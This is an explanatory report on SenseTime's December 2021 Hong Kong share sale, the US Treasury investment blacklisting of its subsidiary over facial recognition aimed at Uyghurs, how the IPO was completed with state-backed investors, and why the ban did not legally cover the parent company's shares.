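# SenseTime's Hong Kong share sale and the US investment blacklist of December 2021

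## What was SenseTime, and why did the US Treasury blacklist it?

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hong Kong. It built its business on computer vision, software that recognises faces, vehicles and other things in pictures and video. On 10 December 2021 it was due to set the price for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on the Hong Kong stock exchange. That day the US Treasury put a SenseTime company on an investment blacklist, citing facial recognition aimed at Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's north-western Xinjiang region. SenseTime postponed the sale, reopened it without American investors and began trading on 30 December.

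Treasury blacklisted SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary with no traded shares. The Hong Kong sale offered shares in its parent, SenseTime Group Inc.

### The company in 2021

Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime in October 2014 with Xu Li, who became its chief executive, and other members of Tang's research lab. By June 2021 it had more than 5,000 staff, about two-thirds of them scientists and engineers, according to *Summary*, the opening chapter of the prospectus for its share sale. There the company also called itself the largest AI software company in Asia by revenue. It was also the biggest seller of computer vision software in China, but with only 11% of a crowded market.

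SenseTime divided its sales into four lines:

| Business line | Main customers | Share of revenue, 2018 | Share of revenue, first half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Business | Property managers, factories, transport and finance firms | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| Smart City | Municipal governments and their departments | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Smart Life | Makers of phones, apps and other devices | 17.8% | 8.9% |
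| Smart Auto | Carmakers | 7.5% | 4.3% |

Smart City is the SenseTime business line relevant to the sanctions. Its software, SenseFoundry, turns live video from around a city into alerts. SenseTime reported having 21 cities as customers at the end of 2018 and 119 by June 2021, in China and abroad. In its prospectus summary, the company said the software monitors public facilities, detects incidents and tracks the effects of natural disasters. The summary did not mention the police, although several Chinese police departments have used SenseTime's SenseTotem and SenseFace systems to find suspects in video footage.

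The company lost money every year. In 2020 it took in RMB3.45 billion (about US$540 million) and reported a net loss of RMB12.16 billion. Most of that loss, RMB10.56 billion, was an accounting effect. SenseTime had raised money by selling preferred shares, which it had to book as a liability that grew as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss of RMB1.81 billion, more than half of revenue, is a better guide to the business's performance. SenseTime could sustain operating losses of this size for some time, since it had RMB19.5 billion in cash and deposits by the middle of 2021.

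Much of that cash came from private investors over twelve funding rounds. SenseTime's *History and Corporate Structure*, another chapter of the prospectus, lists shareholdings just before the sale. Tang's holding company had 21.73%. The Japanese group SoftBank had 14.88% through its Vision Fund, and the e-commerce company Alibaba had 7.59%. Chinese state investors held small stakes, including 0.86% held by the China Internet Investment Fund, which answers to China's internet regulator.

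American investors also held small stakes. The private equity firm Silver Lake held 3.05% and the chipmaker Qualcomm 0.13%. Both bought in during 2018. At the prices of those funding rounds, Silver Lake's shares would have cost about US$210 million and Qualcomm's about US$9.5 million. Global Venturing, a trade publication on corporate investors, also lists the New York firm Tiger Global among the backers of the May 2018 round.

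### The Entity List, October 2019

US restrictions on SenseTime began on 9 October 2019, two years before the share sale, when the Commerce Department added Beijing SenseTime, one of the group's operating subsidiaries, to its Entity List. Exports of US goods and technology to foreign parties on this list need a licence. According to the *Risk Factors* chapter of SenseTime's prospectus, the restriction also covers foreign goods with more than a minimal share of controlled American content, and foreign goods made directly from certain American technology. For an AI company, this mainly affects chips. The Entity List does not restrict who may own a company's shares.

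Commerce listed 28 Chinese bodies in that round. Eight were technology companies, according to The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020). The department said the companies had a role in "human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of "mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities (quoted in Fortune, 2021). SenseTime said at the time that it was "deeply disappointed".

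Fortune also reported that, according to Commerce, Chinese public security agencies had used DeepID, SenseTime's signature face recognition technology, in that campaign. If Commerce did write that, it is a far more specific accusation than the rest. But the words Fortune quotes describe the campaign without naming a product, so it is probably safer to treat the DeepID claim as Fortune's paraphrase.

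When SenseTime filed for its IPO in August 2021, it argued that the US restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime, relying on a legal opinion from the American law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* noted that most people had understood the restrictions to be broader. The following month, Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that SenseTime was using a sister company in Shanghai to sidestep them. SenseTime replied that it had a compliance programme for US export law.

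Axios could not establish which parts of the business the Beijing company ran. SenseTime's prospectus uses the same description for all seven of its main subsidiaries: "Sales of software products and provision of related services." That would not have helped an American supplier work out which SenseTime company it was dealing with.

In the *Risk Factors* section of its prospectus, the company also warned investors that the US government might target other subsidiaries or the whole group. Treasury targeted another subsidiary within about a week after the prospectus was published.

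### From military companies to surveillance companies

Treasury acted under a separate policy that initially targeted companies tied to the Chinese military. In November 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from investing in the traded securities of companies that the US government had identified as Chinese military companies. Selling cameras or face recognition to the police was not enough to bring a company under the order.

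President Biden widened the ban with Executive Order 14032, which he signed on 3 June 2021 and which took effect on 2 August. It amended the earlier order to cover surveillance technology as well as defence. The government can now list a company that operates or used to operate in China's surveillance technology sector, or one that owns or controls such a company. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of Treasury that handles sanctions, was given the job of running the list. The list is formally called the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, or the investment blacklist for short. Wang Wenbin, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the June order by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing its power.

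The blacklist's official name refers to China's military-industrial complex, which causes some confusion about SenseTime. Treasury based its published case against the company entirely on surveillance and did not claim that SenseTime worked for the Chinese military.

The investment blacklist is fairly narrow. It forbids US persons to buy or sell a blacklisted company's publicly traded securities, or derivatives and funds that provide exposure to them. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* later explained that US persons who already own such securities get 365 days to sell them. The blacklist does not stop an American firm from buying a blacklisted company's software or hiring it for a project.

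An asset freeze is much harsher than the investment blacklist. Treasury imposed some freezes on the same day and in the same announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*. The targets included Shohrat Zakir, who had chaired Xinjiang's government, and Erken Tuniyaz, who had taken over as acting chairman. The freeze blocks everything they own that is in the United States or held by Americans, and it bars Americans from nearly all dealings with them. It also extends automatically to any entity in which frozen parties own 50% or more. The blacklist did not freeze SenseTime's assets or stop customers from doing business with it.

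### What Treasury alleged

Treasury made the announcement on 10 December, Human Rights Day, and most of it concerned other targets. Treasury sanctioned 15 people and 10 entities over abuses in Xinjiang, Bangladesh, North Korea and Myanmar. SenseTime was the only company added to the investment blacklist that day, and the announcement covers it in four sentences. Treasury added eight more Chinese firms to the blacklist on 16 December.

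Treasury's legal ground was that SenseTime Group Limited owns or controls a company in the surveillance technology sector, Shenzhen Sensetime Technology Co. Ltd. Treasury described that company as wholly owned. SenseTime's own prospectus lists Shenzhen SenseTime among the subsidiaries that contributed materially to its results.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury said the Shenzhen company had developed facial recognition programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". Treasury gave no product name, customer, date or source for this.

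Outsiders can check Treasury's allegation that the Shenzhen company's patent applications highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

Just before these sentences, Treasury described the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that the Xinjiang police use. Treasury said the police used it to build biometric records on millions of Uyghurs, track their movements, contacts and reading, and flag people as potential threats, some of whom were then sent to detention camps without charge or trial. Treasury put the number of people detained in Xinjiang at more than one million. Beijing denies abuse there and describes the camps as vocational training centres. The passage does not mention SenseTime, and Treasury did not claim anywhere in the announcement that the company supplied any part of the IJOP.

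### How well the accusation holds up

SenseTime is accused of developing technology for recognising Uyghurs. A separate accusation is that the authorities used the company's technology against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The evidence for these two accusations differs greatly in quality.

SenseTime's patent application is good evidence of what it was developing. In January 2021 The Next Web (2021) reported that IPVM, a research group that follows the video surveillance industry, had found references to detecting Uyghurs in patent filings from Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime and others. SenseTime had filed its application in July 2019, according to *Huawei’s patent for technology identifying Uighurs by facial recognition uncovered*, a report from the Christian charity Barnabas Aid. In describing how the invention might serve "security protection", the company gave the examples of "a middle-aged Uighur with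 sunglasses and a beard" and a Uighur person wearing a mask.

Treasury's list of beard, sunglasses and mask matches the patent application almost item for item. "Highlighted" is a bit strong, since these look like worked examples in a description of possible uses. A patent application also describes what an inventor wants to protect, which the company may or may not have sold. Still, people at SenseTime saw picking out a Uyghur in a crowd as a natural use for their software and said so in an official filing.

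SenseTime did not dispute the text. A spokeswoman called the references "regrettable" in BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, and said the patent came before the company's code of ethics for AI, which it had begun to develop in mid-2019. This defence is weak because SenseTime filed the application in July 2019, about when it says it began work on the code, though the inventors may have drafted the text some months earlier. SenseTime promised to update the patent at the next opportunity, while Megvii, a rival in face recognition, told the BBC that it would withdraw its own.

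There was a market for such a feature. Human Rights Watch has described ethnicity tracking as a technical requirement of Chinese police, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*. IPVM separately found an official draft that required Uyghur analytics, and then 12 government projects that implemented the requirement. The projects were spread widely across China, and the buyers included Gansu province's police department and a district of Chongqing. These findings make it more plausible that SenseTime's examples answered real customer demand, but they do not show that SenseTime won any of the contracts. Asking only about Xinjiang is also too narrow, since a camera that flags Uyghurs in Chongqing does much the same harm as one in Xinjiang.

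Press reports from 2019 come closer to showing actual use. That April, The New York Times reported that Chinese authorities were using face recognition systems aimed largely at Uyghurs, and that SenseTime's software had played a part in their development. When the Treasury imposed its ban, The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021) recalled the charge of "automated racism" that came from this episode. But playing a part in development could mean anything from building a dedicated Uyghur detector to supplying a general face recognition library that another firm adapted.

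SenseTime's firmest tie to Xinjiang is a "smart policing" company it set up in November 2017 with Leon Technology, a major supplier of surveillance and data analysis systems in the region. SenseTime sold its stake in 2019, and the news came within days of the reports on ethnic recognition. Accounts differ on what it sold. Fortune (2021) described stakes in Leon itself in an August article, but the Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had left the joint venture, which fits better with how the business started. Either way, SenseTime was a partner in a Xinjiang policing business for about a year and a half, all of it after serious abuses by the region's police had begun, which Treasury dates to at least late 2016. The joint venture's existence doesn't show what it installed or whether any of it sorted people by ethnicity.

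Beyond this, the claim that SenseTime's technology was used against Uyghurs rests mostly on assertion. The Wire China reported in May 2020 that the technology had been used in the surveillance and internment of Uyghurs, citing the US government and experts in surveillance technology. They may well be right, but neither the press reports nor Treasury's four sentences connect a particular SenseTime product to a particular deployment in Xinjiang that singled out Uyghurs. That gap is only weak evidence against the claim, because Chinese procurement records are incomplete. IPVM never found the final version of the draft requirement it was tracking, and called this a common problem with such records.

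SenseTime denied Treasury's accusations and presented itself as a company caught in a dispute between governments. No public evidence decisively disproves its denial that the technology was used in Xinjiang, but its denial that it developed the technology is hard to reconcile with the patent, which the company had called regrettable eleven months earlier.

Under Executive Order 14032, the Treasury can blacklist a company for working in China's surveillance technology sector, now or in the past, so leaving the Leon venture in 2019 did not protect SenseTime. The Treasury does not have to show that anyone used the company's products in Xinjiang or that they could tell ethnic groups apart. SenseTime earned nearly half its revenue from video software for city governments, so it would have had trouble arguing that it was outside the sector, even if it had never filed the patent.

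## How was the share sale stopped and then completed within three weeks?

SenseTime had already shrunk its IPO before Treasury acted. Reuters had earlier reported that the company planned to raise up to US$2 billion, but by the launch in early December the maximum was US$767 million, according to Wu and Murdoch (2021).

SenseTime did not comment on the cut. South China Morning Post's *SenseTime shrinks Hong Kong IPO size by 62 per cent* attributed it to a sell-off in Chinese technology shares over regulation and privacy. The worst case was Didi, a ride-hailing company that had listed in New York that summer. China's internet regulator opened a data security investigation two days after the listing and removed Didi's app from app stores. In early December Didi announced that it would leave New York, and by 9 December its shares were 52% below their IPO price. Beijing was also drafting rules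 that would make some companies pass a cybersecurity review before listing in Hong Kong. The consultation ran until 13 December, and some bankers feared that the rules would apply retrospectively.

Companies raised only about 6% less from IPOs in Hong Kong in the first eleven months of 2021 than in the same period a year earlier, so SenseTime's problem was probably specific to technology shares.

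On 7 December SenseTime began taking orders for 1.5 billion new shares, about 4.5% of the company, at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each. It set aside 10% for the Hong Kong public and offered the rest internationally, including to large American institutions. Orders were to close at noon on 10 December, with pricing the same day and trading from 17 December.

Institutional orders exceeded the shares on offer within hours, and Bamboo Works, a business news site, reported that retail investors had borrowed HK$3 billion to apply for shares. No American bank was underwriting the sale. Wu and Murdoch attributed this to the Entity List, but that list governs exports, so the banks may simply have been cautious.

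### From the leak to the refunds

On Thursday 9 December the Financial Times reported that the US Treasury would blacklist SenseTime the next day. The news surprised the company and its bankers, who were on a call about it late that night, according to a Reuters report in Euronews, *U.S. to put Chinese firm SenseTime on blacklist* (2021). Some American investors, though probably not many, had already placed orders, and it was unclear what would happen to those orders. Lau (2021), in *SenseTime is blacklisted on the day its IPO was due to price*, reported that Americans had shown little interest because SenseTime was already on the Entity List. Most of the institutional orders came from Chinese investors.

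On Friday morning, SenseTime was still meeting investors while asking the stock exchange how to handle a blacklisting. The US Treasury didn't announce the blacklisting until just before midnight in Hong Kong, so the company waited for official word throughout the day it was due to price the shares. Some investors withdrew their orders. People close to SenseTime told Lau that it still wanted to go ahead, perhaps with a smaller sale.

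Treasury may not have chosen the date with the IPO in mind. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. to Add SenseTime to Investment Blacklist Ahead of IPO* cites a source who told Bloomberg that the blacklisting was timed for Human Rights Day. Still, SenseTime's timetable was already public, and a delay of a few days would have led to a very different result.

On Monday 13 December SenseTime postponed the sale and promised to refund every public applicant in full, including fees, on 15 December. It gave the interest earned on the money to a Hong Kong charity, the Community Chest.

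### The supplemental prospectus

Hong Kong investors apply for new shares based on the prospectus, and the company's directors are responsible for its accuracy. SenseTime had published its prospectus three days before the US blacklisted it, so everyone who applied by noon on 10 December had relied on a document that did not mention the blacklisting.

Hong Kong's listing rules require a company to issue a supplemental prospectus if a significant new matter arises before trading starts. SenseTime's directors concluded that the blacklisting was "significant new information" that might affect investors' decisions. Selling shares on the old prospectus would also have been risky because the underwriters could withdraw if they discovered something that would have made it materially incomplete.

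Lau's sources expected a delay of several weeks if SenseTime had to rerun the public offer, and possibly months if it lost a sponsor, one of the banks responsible for bringing a company to the exchange. All three sponsors, China International Capital Corporation, Haitong International and HSBC, stayed. Hong Kong's securities regulator also let SenseTime amend its original prospectus with a supplement that did not repeat all the required contents, provided it was issued by 20 December. SenseTime issued it that day.

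Each step in the new timetable came 13 days after its original date. Investors could place orders from 20 to 23 December, with pricing due on the last day and trading due to start on 30 December. The number of shares and the price range stayed the same.

SenseTime added a risk factor about the blacklist to its *Supplemental Prospectus*. The company warned that the US government might blacklist the parent company too, that existing American shareholders might sell, and that a lack of American buyers could hurt the share price.

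SenseTime also excluded all US persons, and anyone buying on their behalf, from the entire sale, even though its lawyers advised that Americans could still legally buy. It cited the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US regulations. The postponement notice a week earlier had still described the shares as open to American institutions. Unless that was leftover standard wording, SenseTime decided on the exclusion during that week.

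Two underwriters, Guotai Junan Securities (Hong Kong) and BOCOM International Securities, left the sale under an agreement dated 17 December. SenseTime gave no reason. Guotai Junan probably didn't leave because of US sanctions, since another company in its group had agreed on 16 December to buy US$38 million of the shares. Underwriters need the exchange's consent to allocate shares to their own affiliates, so Guotai Junan may have left to avoid that conflict. There is no similar clue about BOCOM's departure.

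### State money replaces foreign funds

The biggest change was in the cornerstone investors, who commit before a sale to buy a fixed amount of shares at the offer price. *Cornerstone Investors*, a chapter of the December prospectus, lists the original commitments, and the supplement lists the revised ones.

| Cornerstone investor | Before the ban (US$ million) | After the ban (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
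| Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund | 200 | 200 |
| Shanghai Xuhui Capital | – | 150 |
| Guosheng Overseas | 20 | 72.5 |
| Guotai Junan Investments | – | 38 |
| SAIC Motor | 30 | 30 |
| Shanghai AI Fund | 5 | 6 |
| Taizhou Culture & Tourism | – | 5.1 |
| HKSTP Venture Fund | – | 5 |
| C-Mer Eye Care | – | 5 |
| Pleiad funds | 50 | – |
| Focustar | 50 | – |
| Hel Ved | 35 | – |
| WT | 30 | – |
| GF Fund | 30 | – |
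| **Total** | **450** | **511.6** |

Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* described the departing funds as mostly overseas investors. That is loosely true. Pleiad, Focustar and Hel Ved invested through Cayman Islands entities, while WT was a Hong Kong fund manager. None was American, but some may have had American clients. Hel Ved's investors, for example, included global institutions and endowments. SenseTime could no longer sell shares to anyone buying for the benefit of Americans, but that restriction cannot fully explain the departures, because GF Fund, a large manager based in Guangzhou, also left.

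The largest new cornerstone investor, Shanghai Xuhui Capital, was less than eight months old and had received all of its capital from the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district. Guosheng Overseas, which belongs to the Shanghai city government, more than tripled its commitment. A state-owned culture and tourism company from the city of Taizhou also invested. Based on the ownership details in the two documents, funds and companies set up or owned by China's central and local governments provided half of the original cornerstone money and about 85% of the new total.

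These commitments also left SenseTime with less to sell to everyone else. At the top price, the 1.5 billion shares were worth HK$5.985 billion, or about US$767.3 million. Cornerstone investors had committed US$450 million before the ban, leaving about US$317 million of shares for other buyers. When their commitments rose to US$511.6 million after the ban, that remainder fell by roughly a fifth, to about US$256 million.

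### The result

SenseTime sold the shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of the range. It raised about HK$5.78 billion (US$740 million) before costs, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised the underwriters. Some reports give US$851 million, which includes 225 million extra shares that the underwriters had allocated to investors using borrowed stock. The company would be paid for those only if the underwriters took up an option to buy new shares, which they had not done when SenseTime announced the results on 29 December.

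Retail demand held up better than early reports suggested. When orders closed, brokers estimated that the public had ordered about HK$2 billion of shares, making that part of the sale 2.3 times oversubscribed. Yiu (2021), in *SenseTime’s Hong Kong IPO oversubscribed, minus American investors after US sanctions*, noted that this was below the four times estimated before the ban. But SenseTime's *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results* reported valid applications for 777.5 million shares, 5.18 times the 150 million available. Counting only the excess over the shares available, as the brokers did, the offer was about 4.2 times oversubscribed, slightly more than the estimate before the ban. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate counted only borrowed money and was made before orders closed. The ban may have put off some retail investors, but these figures do not show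 that it did.

Institutional demand was weaker, with international orders at only 1.5 times the shares on offer. The cornerstone investors had already committed to buy more than three-quarters of those shares. Three more investors linked to Shanghai's state asset manager bought a combined 236 million shares, worth about US$116 million. Together with the cornerstones, they received almost three-quarters of all the shares allocated, counting the 225 million extra ones.

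SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December, 17 days after the company had called off its sale. They rose as high as HK$4.74 that day and closed at HK$4.13, up 7.3%, according to South China Morning Post's *SenseTime rises 7 per cent in Hong Kong debut after surprise surge*. The rise is little evidence of what investors in general thought SenseTime was worth, because shareholders had agreed not to sell 98.59% of the company's shares for at least six months, with limited exceptions, so a fairly small amount of buying could move the price.

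### Why the price was low

The price of HK$3.85 a share was low only within SenseTime's own price range. It valued the whole company at about HK$128 billion (US$16.4 billion), around 30 times its 2020 revenue, which is generous for a business with large operating losses. The sale was also small only in comparison with the reported US$2 billion plan.

The ban explains little of this directly. SenseTime had set its price range before the leak and never changed it, so within that range the ban could have lowered the final price by at most 14 Hong Kong cents a share, or about US$27 million across the sale. The ban's full effect may have been larger, because without the extra state money SenseTime might have had to cut the range, sell fewer shares or abandon the sale. Earlier US policy probably did some damage too, since the Entity List had already put off American investors.

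China's technology crackdown is a better explanation for the smaller sale. The target had already fallen by more than US$1.2 billion before the Financial Times published its report, while Didi's share price was collapsing and Beijing was writing new rules for listings. It is harder to judge how much the crackdown lowered SenseTime's valuation, because a company can also raise less money by selling fewer shares.

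SenseTime was losing money, and its revenue growth had slowed from over 50% in 2019 to under 20% in 2020, according to Yicai Global. These weaknesses help explain why it had little room to hold out for a better price once investors had turned against Chinese technology companies. They were not new in December, so they do not explain a sudden cut.

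## Did the ban legally stop Americans from buying the shares?

Americans could legally have bought shares in SenseTime's IPO and continued buying them in Hong Kong afterwards. Treasury had blacklisted only a subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, and not the parent company whose shares were on sale, SenseTime Group Inc.

The U.S. Treasury Department's announcement made it easy to confuse the blacklisted company with the whole group. It gave the company's full name, SenseTime Group Limited, and then shortened it to "SenseTime", which is what most people call the group. Reporters also took it to mean the whole group. South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* said the blacklist stops Americans from buying the company's stock, which is normally true of a blacklisted company but was wrong in this case.

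### Which company the list covers

The entry in OFAC's official notice (2021) names SenseTime Group Limited, with the alias SenseTime Group Ltd and an address in Hong Kong's Science Park. It does not mention SenseTime Group Inc.

That omission mostly answers the question. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a set of published answers about the ban, states that it applies only to entities "whose names exactly match" those on the list. "Inc." and "Limited" distinguish two legal entities here, and only the Cayman Islands parent, SenseTime Group Inc., had shares to sell.

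OFAC also states that its 50 percent rule, which extends asset freezes to companies at least half owned by their targets, does not apply to the investment blacklist. This exemption made no difference to SenseTime Group Limited's parent, because the rule only extends restrictions from an owner to the companies it owns. If OFAC had applied it, the ban would have spread to Shenzhen SenseTime and other subsidiaries of SenseTime Group Limited.

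Treasury could have listed the parent company, SenseTime Group Inc. It had listed SenseTime Group Limited for owning Shenzhen SenseTime, and the executive order also covers indirect owners such as the parent.

### Why the parent's shares were not "derivative"

The ban on derivatives and other exposure to a blacklisted company's traded securities is broad. For example, Americans may not invest in an index fund that holds any of those securities, however small their share of the fund. Shareholders in the parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., have a stake in the profits of SenseTime Group Limited, so it is reasonable to ask whether the parent's shares were a banned form of exposure.

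SenseTime's American law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concluded that Americans could buy shares in the IPO, trade them on the exchange later and keep any they already owned. SenseTime summarised the firm's opinion in its supplemental prospectus. The firm argued that the order bans exposure to a blacklisted company's publicly traded securities, not exposure to its business. The blacklisted company, SenseTime Group Limited, had no such securities and did not intend to issue any, so its parent's shares could not derive from them.

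SenseTime paid for this advice, and OFAC was not bound by it. The firm also relied on OFAC guidance that discusses the subsidiaries of a blacklisted company but not its parents. Applying that guidance to a parent is only a small extension, given the exact-name rule.

The order also forbids transactions meant to evade the ban. An evasion charge would be hard to bring here, because SenseTime had filed for the IPO in August, four months before the blacklisting, and did not set up a new parent company to get around the list.

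### The dates

The ban would not yet have applied in December even if Treasury had named the parent. For companies that Treasury adds to the list, the ban starts 60 days after the listing. In this case it would have started on 8 February 2022, 40 days after SenseTime's shares began trading.

American buyers could have traded the shares freely for less than six weeks. From 8 February 2022 they could not have bought any more, and they could have sold only to get rid of their holdings, until 10 December 2022. OFAC counts the 365 days for selling from the day SenseTime was blacklisted, so they would have had about ten months to sell after the ban began. Most of SenseTime's existing shareholders had also agreed not to sell for at least six months after trading began, so the Americans among them would have had only from about the end of June until the December deadline.

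Americans who own blacklisted securities do not have to sell them. OFAC allows them to keep the securities after the 365-day selling period and continue receiving cash dividends, but not to reinvest those dividends in more shares. Once the period ends, they cannot sell until OFAC grants permission or the restriction ends. A US financial institution that receives a late sell order must reject it and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

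The ban did cover shares in some other Chinese companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2022) announced that it would remove four of these companies from indices it runs for investors who must follow US, UK or EU sanctions. The removals took effect on 14 February 2022, the day the ban on those shares began. One of the four was Leon Technology, SenseTime's former partner in the Xinjiang policing business. The ban stopped Americans from buying shares in Leon but not in SenseTime.

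### Why SenseTime still turned Americans away

SenseTime's stated reason for excluding US investors, the "dynamic and evolving" regulations, is vague. Its warning that Treasury might list the parent company next is more concrete. Treasury could have done that by adding one entry to its list. If it had done so a week after the IPO, new American shareholders would soon have been unable to trade their shares normally.

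The exclusion was wider than the ban would have been, because SenseTime combined the executive order's definition of a US person with the one in US securities law. But the exclusion covered only the sale, so Americans could buy the shares from other investors once trading began. The company was probably trying to protect itself and its underwriters from trouble over the one transaction they controlled.

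The blacklisting therefore kept American money out of SenseTime's IPO even though it legally restricted none of the company's existing securities. The index provider FTSE Russell also went further than the ban required. Citing comments from its indices' users, it decided to delete blacklisted companies even from indices where OFAC's guidance would have allowed them to stay (*Executive Order 13959*, 2021). Such caution makes sense for a large fund, because a mistake about sanctions could be expensive and giving up one Chinese stock costs very little.

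SenseTime did not give up much by excluding Americans, since they had shown little interest in the IPO before the blacklisting. A company that depended on American investors might have relied on its lawyers' advice and risked selling to them.

### Treasury's letter of January 2023

Treasury's view became public about 13 months after the listing, when FTSE Russell cited a letter from Treasury in announcing that SenseTime "is not currently subject to US sanctions prohibiting US investors from holding shares". IPVM's *SenseTime Stock Jumps After Confirmation Not Currently Subject To US Sanctions* (2023) quoted the statement and reported that the shares rose by as much as 21% on Friday 27 January. By 31 January they were up more than 35%.

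FTSE Russell very likely meant that Americans could invest in SenseTime normally. Its wording is slightly odd, because Americans may hold even a blacklisted company's shares, but FTSE Russell had no reason to ask Treasury about a right that every shareholder already had.

The jump is more surprising than the letter, because Hughes Hubbard & Reed's opinion had been public in the supplemental prospectus since 20 December 2021. If investors had read and trusted it, confirmation from Treasury should hardly have moved the price. Many apparently either thought that the ban covered the shares or doubted that Treasury agreed with SenseTime's lawyers. Some traders may also have expected index funds to start buying. On any of these explanations, the blacklisting had discouraged investors from buying shares that it did not cover. The size of the jump is a poor measure of this effect, since 21% was the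 day's peak and other news can also move a share price.

### The earlier argument about the Entity List

SenseTime had already made nearly the same argument about exports. According to Axios, the Commerce Department's original Entity List entry covered SenseTime generally, but the department changed it in 2020 to name Beijing SenseTime. That change allowed the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed to argue that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing company. The firm relied on Commerce's guidance that a listing does not automatically apply to a company's legally distinct parents, subsidiaries or sister companies.

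SenseTime told investors in August 2021 that the Entity List had not had "any material adverse impact" on its business. But Beijing SenseTime, the group company on the list, owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material. In July the copyright notice on the group's main website still named Beijing SenseTime, but by 20 August, the day SenseTime filed its prospectus, it named Shanghai SenseTime. A copyright notice has no effect on export law, but the timing suggests that SenseTime wanted to distance the group from Beijing SenseTime.

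The export argument was legally sound but harder to apply honestly. If Shanghai SenseTime buys American chips, its staff can pass them to colleagues at Beijing SenseTime, and outsiders would struggle to find out. Commerce forbids this. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, warns in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) that a company acting as a front for a listed one is probably breaking the law. The investment ban leaves less room for cheating, because everyone can see which company issued a share.

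The Entity List entry, however, restricted Beijing SenseTime, a working company that might want American technology, whereas the investment blacklist entry restricted trading in securities that SenseTime Group Limited had never issued.

### A loophole or a plain reading?

IPVM called the distinction between the two companies a "legal loophole" that SenseTime's law firm had exploited. Within three weeks of the ban, SenseTime had raised US$740 million by selling shares that Americans were free to trade. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project said in The Guardian's *US sanctioned China's top facial recognition firm over Uyghur concerns* (2022) that the investment ban could be a powerful tool, but that more could be done to keep people from funding abuses.

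Still, there is a good case for reading sanctions literally. Brokers and fund managers have to check huge numbers of trades. They can match a name against a list, but they cannot reliably guess which affiliates of a listed company Treasury also meant to cover. If the ban covered parent companies without naming them, investors would have to trace the ownership of every Chinese company they traded, and many would probably stop trading Chinese shares. OFAC chose the exact-name rule itself, and if a listing misses the intended company, it can add another name.

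Treasury is therefore more to blame than the lawyers, who applied its published guidance. It is unclear why Treasury named the subsidiary. Perhaps it wanted to shame SenseTime without trapping American shareholders such as Silver Lake. An oversight seems more likely, because naming a company with no traded securities does almost nothing to advance a ban on trading securities. By January 2023, though, Treasury knew about the gap and had left it open.

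### Whether the gap has closed

The gap in the investment blacklist still appears to be open. In 2026 SpyLedger, an online tracker of surveillance companies, still named SenseTime Group Limited as the blacklisted company, though it also repeated the common mistake that Americans may not trade SenseTime's shares. Index providers seem willing to include the parent company's shares. SenseTime (2026) announced that MSCI, whose indices many international funds follow, was adding them to the MSCI China Index after the close of trading on 27 February 2026.

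Commerce tried to close part of the gap in its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. This affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, adds stakes together, so two companies on the list with 35% and 15% of a third would bring it under the restrictions. The restrictions would also cover any company that the third one half-owned.

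The agency's reasons closely match SenseTime's case. The agency explained that under the old standard, blacklisted companies could set up new firms to get around the restrictions, and officials then had to find those firms and blacklist them one at a time.

Even so, the rule would have had little effect on SenseTime. It would cover companies that Beijing SenseTime owns, but not Beijing SenseTime's own owners. Commerce confirmed in guidance, reproduced in Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), that the rule applies downward, "not upward to owners of listed entities". A sister company such as Shanghai SenseTime would not be covered either, unless Beijing SenseTime or other listed companies owned at least half of it. The agency only urges exporters to take extra care with the parents of listed companies, and with companies that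 have close ties to a listed one, such as shared board members.

| Restriction | Reaches majority-owned subsidiaries? | Reaches the parent? | Reaches sister companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment blacklist | No | No | No |
| Entity List, rules now in force | No | Only if the entry says so | No |
| Entity List, under the affiliates rule | Yes | Only if the entry says so | Only if listed companies own at least half |

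The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, SenseTime's old argument about the Entity List is therefore as strong as it was in 2021.

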